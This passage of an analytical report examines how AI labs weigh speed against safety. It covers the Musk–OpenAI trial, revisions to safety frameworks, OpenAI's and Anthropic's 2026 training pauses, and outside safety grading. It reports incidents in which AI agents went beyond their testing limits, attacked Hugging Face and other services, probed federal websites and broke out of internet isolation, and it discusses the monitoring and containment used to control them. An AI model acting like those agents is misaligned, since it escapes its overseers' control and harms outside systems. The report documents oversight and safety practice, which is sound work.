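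According to Farrow and Marantz, McCauley found out when an employee took her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, recalled that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, also testified about the release at the trial. She didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that everyone would follow the process reliably once models became more powerful. Mowshowitz thinks the release did lasting damage because later models learned from text that included "Sydney", the persona of Bing's chatbot. But this would probably have happened anyway once Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely.

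Several people who held different positions at OpenAI describe the missed review, so the claim is among the best supported in the dispute. The missed review shows that OpenAI failed at least once to hold its largest investor to its safety process. The failure to tell the board is harder to excuse, since informing the directors would have taken almost no effort and delayed no product. This one case doesn't establish how often OpenAI skipped other reviews.

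Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert for Musk, said a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. As an expert witness, Schizer answered on the assumption that the lawyer would prove the facts, so his testimony is not evidence that the release happened this way.

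### A trial about a charity

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by abandoning the nonprofit's mission. He later added Microsoft as a defendant. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that he wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit and asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure. The three-week trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

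The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept the dangers of AI out of the trial. Musk's lawyers planned to call Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on uncontrolled AI, but she ruled that he couldn't discuss catastrophe or extinction. Piedmont Exedra's report on the fourth day quotes her telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI". When Musk's lawyer Molo insisted that extinction was a real risk, she replied that it was ironic that his client was developing the same technology.

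The jury still heard quite a lot about safety at OpenAI. Campbell testified that when she joined in 2021 the company was "very research-focused" and people often talked about AGI and safety, but that over time it became "more like a product-focused organization". She worried that the directors who arrived after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. When OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024, it offered members a chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and she thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without it.

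Campbell's farewell message to colleagues, written long before the trial, is gentler but consistent with this. She thanked OpenAI for supporting neglected and "slightly weird" policy research, and wrote that she could no longer see a place for herself to do it there. So she doesn't seem to have made up her reasons for leaving in order to help Musk. Her description of a shift towards products is also believable because OpenAI launched ChatGPT while she worked there. But a company can feel more product-focused to its researchers because it has hired many product engineers, even if it hasn't cut any safety researchers.

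TechCrunch reports that Campbell accepted under cross-examination that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build AGI. Piedmont Exedra quotes her as saying that the computing power for commercial products was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". These answers are compatible because, under OpenAI's Charter, the company also fulfills its mission if it helps someone else build beneficial AGI. She also said that building a superintelligent model without the right safety measures wouldn't fit the mission she had signed up for.

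Second, she conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. This hurt Musk's image as the defender of safety but did not refute her criticism of OpenAI, which could be more careful than xAI and still fall short of its own promises.

### How OpenAI answered

Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He also said the founders had believed that no one person should control AGI, and that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI for himself and, after his death, for his children.

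The argument about money is plausible, since the founders had concluded by 2017 that they couldn't compete on donations, and Musk gave only $38 million. It explains why OpenAI needed investors, but not how OpenAI divided their money between products and safety, which was Leike's complaint. A Microsoft lawyer came closer to this question by asking Schizer whether lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission, given that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. Schizer answered only that it could have had more. If OpenAI isn't short of money, it is harder to blame a lack of funds for a safety team's shortage of chips.

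Other OpenAI witnesses denied that the company had abandoned its safety commitments. One, its "chief futurist", testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company-wide meeting for questioning Musk's commitment to safety (Miller, 2026). *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk also admitted he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI publishes them.

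Musk's lawyers challenged Altman's honesty. Asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. He said he believed he was trustworthy, and acknowledged hearing that business associates had called him a liar.

### What the court decided

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk had three years to sue from when he knew of the alleged breach. Microsoft's lawyer had shown the court a 2020 post in which Musk called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft".

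The Decoder (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits and did not consider the allegations. They also didn't consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted with "unclean hands" by trying to hire its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk, who promised to appeal, wrote that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity.

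The court made no finding on whether OpenAI neglected safety, skipped reviews or misled its board. A ruling on Musk's main claims might not have settled these questions either. The jury could have decided those claims on whether his donations came with conditions, which OpenAI denied, and whether investors received too much of the charity's wealth, without judging how careful the company was about safety.

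### How far to trust the witnesses

Witnesses in court risk punishment for lying, and the other side can question them, so their testimony about events they saw in person is more reliable than an anonymous interview. An oath adds much less to the reliability of opinions, such as Campbell's comparison with xAI. Each side also chooses its own witnesses, and press accounts of the trial give enough background on the main witnesses to show why each might be biased.

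| Witness | How they knew about safety at OpenAI | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Rosie Campbell | Worked on AGI readiness, 2021–2024 | OpenAI dissolved her team |
| Tasha McCauley | Board member, 2018–2023 | Lost her fight with Altman |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Co-founded her own AI startup |
| Shivon Zilis | Board member | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him |
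| David Schizer | No inside knowledge | Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000 |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Defendant who could have lost his job |

Rivalry can't explain all the criticism. Leike went to Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded, and Sutskever and Murati started companies that compete with OpenAI for staff and investors. But McCauley and Campbell described similar problems, and neither is known for running a competitor. Campbell and Murati are also more convincing because they said things that didn't help their side. Campbell admitted that the model in India was not very dangerous, and Murati wanted to keep the boss she criticized.

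Sutskever and Amodei wrote their memos at or near the time of the events, before either had his own company to promote, so hindsight distorted the memos less than it distorts an interview in 2026. But Sutskever was building a case for firing Altman and would have had little reason to include examples of him being careful. Readers of the New Yorker also see only the passages its reporters chose. Anonymity lets people talk when they fear for their jobs or shares, but outsiders can't check whether four anonymous sources had separate knowledge or had all heard the same story from one colleague.

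Resignation statements are also a biased sample, because unhappy employees are more likely to leave and much more likely to explain why. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and 200 of them think it neglects safety. In one year, 40 of these critics (20%) and 80 of the other employees (10%) leave. If half of the departing critics publish their reasons but only one in twenty of the others do, the public hears from 20 critics and 4 others, although critics made up only a fifth of the staff. Employees who stay are a biased sample too, because they still depend on the company for their pay.

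Most of this evidence is about OpenAI between 2019 and 2024. It is much better for establishing particular events, such as the missed review in India, than for measuring how labs divide their effort between building AGI and making it safe. Leike's statement that safety had taken a backseat, for example, could mean that safety got a tenth of what it needed or nine-tenths.

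## Decisions in which speed and safety collided

Leike's claim is hard to measure, but a decision to postpone a model or release it on time has a date and can often be compared with a written rule. Many of these rules are in the labs' safety frameworks, policies that specify which safeguards a model needs given its abilities. In 2025 the labs mostly kept to their schedules and reduced or delayed safety work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training.

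### Shorter tests and a clause about rivals

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time that staff and outside groups got to test new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. For o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to launch, some had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

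OpenAI answered that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation suits tests that a computer can run and score, such as whether a model can exploit a known software flaw, but it is a less convincing answer for dangers that nobody has thought to write a test for. Those dangers may be the ones that take two months to find.

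OpenAI released o3 on April 16, so the testing doesn't seem to have delayed it. A day earlier, OpenAI had announced a new version of its safety framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably meaning more protective than the other developer's.

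The reasoning is that a lab's safeguards do little good if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 50. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 60, remain more protective than the rival, and argue that the world is hardly less safe because criminals would use the rival's model anyway. But if the rival later improves to 90, OpenAI's model becomes the easier one to misuse. The clause sets conditions for lowering the safeguards, but OpenAI's announcement of it gives none for raising them again.

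The argument also works much better for misuse than for accidents. A criminal who can't use one model can switch to another, so two unsafe models may be little worse than one. But if a lab loses control of its own model during training, a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce the damage. The pauses of August 2026 were about accidents of this kind, and OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in its main statements on them.

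### Late documents at Google DeepMind and xAI

Labs usually describe a new model, including the results of its safety tests, in a document called a model card or system card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, xAI and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they carried them out. The promise was voluntary and set no deadline for reports on individual models.

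Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and opened it to free users within days, but didn't publish a model card until April 16. It said the release was experimental and the card would follow when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul promise, which the company denied. The "experimental" label is harder to defend for a model that almost anyone can use than for one being tried by a few hundred volunteers, because the risk of misuse depends on who has access.

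xAI was later still. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but missed that deadline and finished in August. In July it launched Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The results appeared in a model card about six weeks after the launch.

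A missing document doesn't prove that a lab skipped the tests, but outsiders can't check them in time to influence the launch if the card arrives six weeks late. Publishing on time would have required little sacrifice, since writing up finished tests takes a few people a few weeks at most, and the lab could start before the launch. Labs seem to have delayed because the write-up was a low priority and nobody made it a condition of release, rather than because they faced a hard choice between speed and safety.

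### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

Anthropic made the industry's best-known promise to slow down for safety. In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it committed to pausing the training of more powerful models, or delaying their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind what the policy required. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with one that depends much more on what its competitors do.

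| | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would hold back | When its safeguards fell short of the policy's requirements | When its leaders think it is ahead in the race and also see a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Role of competitors | Anthropic could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every lab should do |
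| Public reporting | Results of tests against set thresholds | Regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap |

The change was less sudden than it appears from the two texts. In an October 2024 revision, Anthropic had already allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted a similar provision six months later.

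Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TIME that stopping the company's model training wouldn't help anyone, and that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic also applied its 2023 argument for working at the frontier to its own promise, arguing that if only the careful developers stopped, the careless ones would set the pace.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, took Anthropic's abandoned pledge to mean that if the company thought its tools' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". That is a fair summary of the pledge's spirit, although Anthropic wrote the requirements itself and had put off writing those for its most advanced models.

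Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read a draft of the new policy. He told TIME that the change was understandable but a bad sign for the world, because it suggested that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He liked the plan for regular risk reports but worried that, without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

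The new condition resembles a result in the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. If three labs are close together, though, each may honestly believe that another is leading, and then none has to stop. Anthropic's leaders also judge both parts of the condition, the lead and the risk.

Anthropic lost some credibility through the revision, which showed that it would withdraw a safety commitment when keeping it became hard. The revision didn't cost the company money or delay any model. Revising a promise publicly is still better than quietly neglecting it, as OpenAI did with its 20% compute pledge, because Anthropic's employees and critics at least knew in February which promise no longer applied.

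### OpenAI stops some training in August

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

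Pressure to apply that rule grew quickly. In July and September 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond the limits set for them during testing or training, and in July they attacked Hugging Face and other outside services. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, a different model from the ones involved in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

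OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, gives the most detail on what the company paused. Right after the July incident, OpenAI paused jobs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each job before letting it resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. A significant number of Astra jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

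OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to these systems first. For a few weeks, when secure computing capacity was scarce, safety researchers got it first instead of having their requests refused, which is small but direct evidence about OpenAI's priorities.

But smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Whether this satisfied the framework depends on how one reads "halt". Strictly, the instruction applies once a model has Critical capability, and on August 7 OpenAI had only failed to rule that out. The framework also calls for OpenAI to have "specified" the safeguards, which could mean writing down a standard before the company fully meets it. It does require enough protection during development, but OpenAI's leaders decide what is enough, on the advice of an internal safety group and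 with oversight from a board committee.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It launched Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Safety concerns changed the product as well as its release date. At launch, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It also added monitoring that could stop a customer's task, and warned that this monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to draw models into attacking surrounding systems instead of solving their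 task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to several long-running alignment projects, so the pause can't explain all of the improvement.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. Experts told Forlini that the compute for investigating the July incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes idle time and engineering. The new monitoring adds a continuing overhead of roughly 20%.

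Before July, OpenAI had chosen to concentrate its monitoring on the jobs it considered riskiest and hadn't monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that keeping close track of agents' records was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had presumably saved some compute by monitoring less, and some of the delay in August came from catching up.

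Altman presented the pause as something the company had always promised to do if capabilities got ahead of safety and alignment. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. That seems somewhat inconsistent with *Path to Astra*, which says the company paused training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. Perhaps OpenAI wanted to present the measures as a general tightening of standards and not an emergency repair, though they were both.

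Meanwhile OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes it had announced by then mostly added requirements, including safeguards that start earlier in training, although changing a rule just as it starts to bind invites suspicion. Anthropic's February revision, by contrast, had weakened its commitment to pausing.

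### The September pause

The restart on August 28 lasted 23 days, until the incident on September 20. OpenAI stopped the training run in which the incident happened, then extended the pause to nearly everything its best models did internally.

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, the largest planned run, and many Astra jobs | The affected run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
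| What continued | Smaller runs and tests, other research, product work | ChatGPT and access for outside developers |
| Required for restart | Better isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further attacks on the system by OpenAI's own testers |
| End | August 28 for the largest run | October 1, but not for the affected run |

OpenAI had written a safety case for this training, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second seems to have been correct. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training") reported that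 the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it 3 minutes later.

This makes the August pause look less thorough. One of the improvements OpenAI made before restarting was to isolate risky jobs from the internet, and that isolation failed less than a month later. But the monitoring OpenAI had expanded in August probably limited the consequences, and the company rated this incident less severe than the earlier ones.

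*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. But OpenAI first decided to stop the affected run and announced the wider halt only on September 25, so all the listed work may have been paused at once for closer to six days than eleven.

OpenAI decided never to restart the affected run, although its training already penalized the model for such behavior. It planned a new run with more alignment measures, so it gave up at least some finished work. Losing that work is a more definite sacrifice than pausing, because a company can later make up for a few idle days by using more chips.

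OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Hours before announcing the halt, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. Public pressure and the internal safety findings came at almost the same time, so it's difficult to tell how much each contributed to the pause.

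Three days into the announced halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The September incident illustrates the problem, because one of the main premises in OpenAI's argument that the training was safe turned out to be wrong.

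OpenAI had barred live internet access from frontier training by the time it resumed that training, a change it announced on October 23, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In November it added that its strongest models continually test the containment and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also said that a model needs one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. These steps make the next pause easier to carry out, but they don't give anyone outside the company the power to order one.

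### Anthropic says it needn't pause

In mid-August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic said publicly that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Axios noted that the companies had reversed roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Some of Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems during testing, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection.

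A little over two weeks later, the contrast became much weaker. Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic hadn't given the exact dates, but some of that training may have been paused when the company said that no pause was required.

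The two statements are compatible, because a company can pause when its policy doesn't require it to. But anyone who read only the first would have misunderstood what Anthropic was doing. For several weeks the company had held back some training without invoking any public promise to do so, half a year after weakening the promise it had made.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. 北京商报 listed this among the company's responses to the incidents, but according to Nolan the move began in April, well before them. This is one of the few public figures for how many staff a lab has moved from products to protective work. The group is nearly four times the size of Anthropic's technical safety staff in 2025, which one outside estimate put at 40, although securing computer systems is a different job from aligning models.

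Outsiders welcomed the pauses, with reservations. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, thought OpenAI's pause was a positive sign, but argued that pacing should mean giving a lab enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of setting a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, believed OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and thought more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety and ethics staff had recently left, including Heidecke, who had defended the shorter tests in 2025.

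Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. Serious preventative controls still seemed to him to be missing, and OpenAI's September incident soon gave that view some support. The OpenAI employee known as roon was pleased with the pauses too, but hoped that next time the labs would act before losing control of something.

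### Amodei calls for a slowdown

On September 12, Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, going much further than Anthropic had in August. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), came just days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that more capable agents with the same flaws could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.

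He also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during one. He thinks researchers can now learn an almost endless amount from models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it for alignment.

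This is a better argument for slowing down than a general wish to be careful, because it gives the extra time a purpose. But a lab can also use it to justify almost any delay in pausing, since it can always say that today's models are too weak to teach it much and that a pause would be more useful later. Amodei answers that the time for a useful pause has come, and the summer's incidents make that believable.

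His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, so they would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

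Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. That step doesn't slow development by itself. Its main purpose is to let each lab verify that the others are keeping later promises. Amodei wanted the slowdown to come through coordination, which he said would give labs time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead.

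Other AI leaders quickly joined the call, including Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported on the support two days after the essay appeared. The US government was less keen. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said, in the week of the essay, that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Two weeks later Trump agreed with China's president to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

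In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a government role in pacing the most dangerous training. One of the speed limits would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

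He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI can't be built safely, which would require its leaders to give up the belief on which they founded the company. That condition is much harder to meet than the one in the 2023 policy, under which Anthropic was supposed to pause if it hadn't met its own safety requirements for a particular model.

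Amodei also admits that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other labs but speeds the field up. He says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. The summer pause fits that description, though Anthropic hasn't said how much it gave up.

### What actually changed

Sorted by what gave way, the decisions fall into two groups, with the early ones on the side of the schedule.

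| Decision | Schedule | Product | Rules and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing of o3, 2025 | Kept | No known change | Some testers got less than a week |
| Google DeepMind's and xAI's model cards, 2025 | Kept | No known change | Safety results published weeks late |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Unaffected | Unaffected | Weaker promise to pause |
| OpenAI's August pause | Parts of training and Astra's release delayed | More refusals, restricted cyber abilities | Framework under revision |
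| Anthropic's summer pause | Some training delayed by weeks | No known change | Tighter internal security |
| OpenAI's September pause | Up to 11 days lost, one run abandoned | ChatGPT unaffected | No live internet in frontier training |
| Amodei's essays | No delay announced | Unaffected | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic |

OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days, or 7% of a year, whereas Amodei wants an extra year or two. The actual effect could be smaller, because other research continued, or larger, because the largest run was on hold for longer than two weeks. Either way, the pauses gave OpenAI time to repair its security and monitoring, but they were far too short for the kind of alignment research Amodei has in mind.

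Every pause followed an incident, or at least a test result that the company could no longer dismiss. No lab is known to have stopped a major training run because of a forecast. If a danger gives no warning, a lab that waits for an incident may act too late. The sample is biased, however, because labs announce pauses that make them look responsible, and managers don't publicize the risky experiments they drop.

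OpenAI slowed down in August while its closest competitor publicly said it had no need to do the same, which is some evidence that OpenAI's concern about safety is sincere. But agents that break into other companies' systems also expose their developer to lawsuits and embarrassment, which are especially unwelcome just before a stock-market listing. The commercial and safety reasons for slowing down largely coincided that month, so the pause is weaker evidence than giving up a safe and profitable product would have been.

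Both companies acted alone when the problem was in their own systems and asked for common rules when the sacrifice would have been larger. The economic models would lead us to expect this, because a lab that fixes a leaky test environment gets most of the benefit itself, while much of the benefit of slower progress goes to everyone else. OpenAI's policy agenda promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and to seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

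It is easy for a company to call for common rules before anyone has drafted them. The New York politician Alex Bores accused technology companies of a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reported that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI's support for an audit bill in California complicates the charge, though a company can favor audits in general and still fight the most demanding proposals.

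Altman, Brockman and OpenAI have since proposed limits on how far future systems can exceed human abilities. At each threshold, labs would have to show that their safeguards are adequate. They described OpenAI's own pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified where the threshold should be or what a lab would have to do to pass.

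## What outside assessors found

Labs choose which pauses and test results to announce, so outside groups have tried to judge the labs independently. Some grade the companies on published documents and questionnaires. In 2026 a few also arranged to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they could see unpublished data.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The best-known grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, updates the index about twice a year. For the July edition, seven volunteer experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct in six areas. They relied on public material, such as research papers, policies and news reports, and on an optional company survey. Scores follow American grade points, so a C is 2.0 and a C+ is 2.3.

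| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety framework | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
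| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so its lower grade doesn't necessarily mean its practices got much worse. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Anthropic also ranked first in 2024, with a C, and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

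Every company did worst, or tied for worst, on existential safety, which covers the control of much more powerful AI. The panel called their efforts "entirely inadequate". It doubted that interpretability or reading a model's reasoning would be enough, because "detection is not prevention". In the previous edition, companies also scored only Ds and Fs in this area, and the institute said none of them had a plan for safe superintelligence, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025).

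The panel also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the labs' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative. The grades came out before OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training that summer, so they don't reflect those pauses.

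Some of the criticism has little to do with how labs divide their effort. For instance, the panel objected to Anthropic's military work. The index also mentions US allegations that leading Chinese companies have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

Several panel members are also known for worrying about AI. They include Stuart Russell, whom Musk's lawyers wanted as a witness against OpenAI, and Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Less worried graders might have given higher marks for existential safety. The panel failed Musk's own company, xAI, so it is very unlikely to have been favoring him.

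### What the grades miss

A company can improve its grade by publishing more, without running any more safety experiments. Information sharing is one of the six areas, and the published scores are consistent with all six counting equally. If they do, matching Anthropic's score for information sharing would raise xAI's overall score by about 0.4 points, from an F to roughly a D.

Survey answers can also be accurate but leave out important details. In answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and other outside groups that had tested early versions of its o3 model. Three months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that some testers got less than a week to run their tests.

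Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models rates only transparency. For example, its *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes a point for disclosing the name of the program that collects web pages for training and how website owners can block it. That information is useful to publishers but unrelated to how much OpenAI spends on safety.

Graders who rely on public sources and surveys can't know how a company uses its chips unless the company tells them. More than two months after the July index, Anthropic published its estimate that 6% of its R&D compute went to safety research. Good marks for testing also don't guarantee safe operations. OpenAI led the index in risk assessment, partly because of its broad range of tests, in the same month that its models attacked Hugging Face. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly notes that the scores don't certify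 how safely any particular model behaves in use.

The nonprofit METR used a different method for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could go into the public version.

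### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR next studied a single company in more depth. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. It published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

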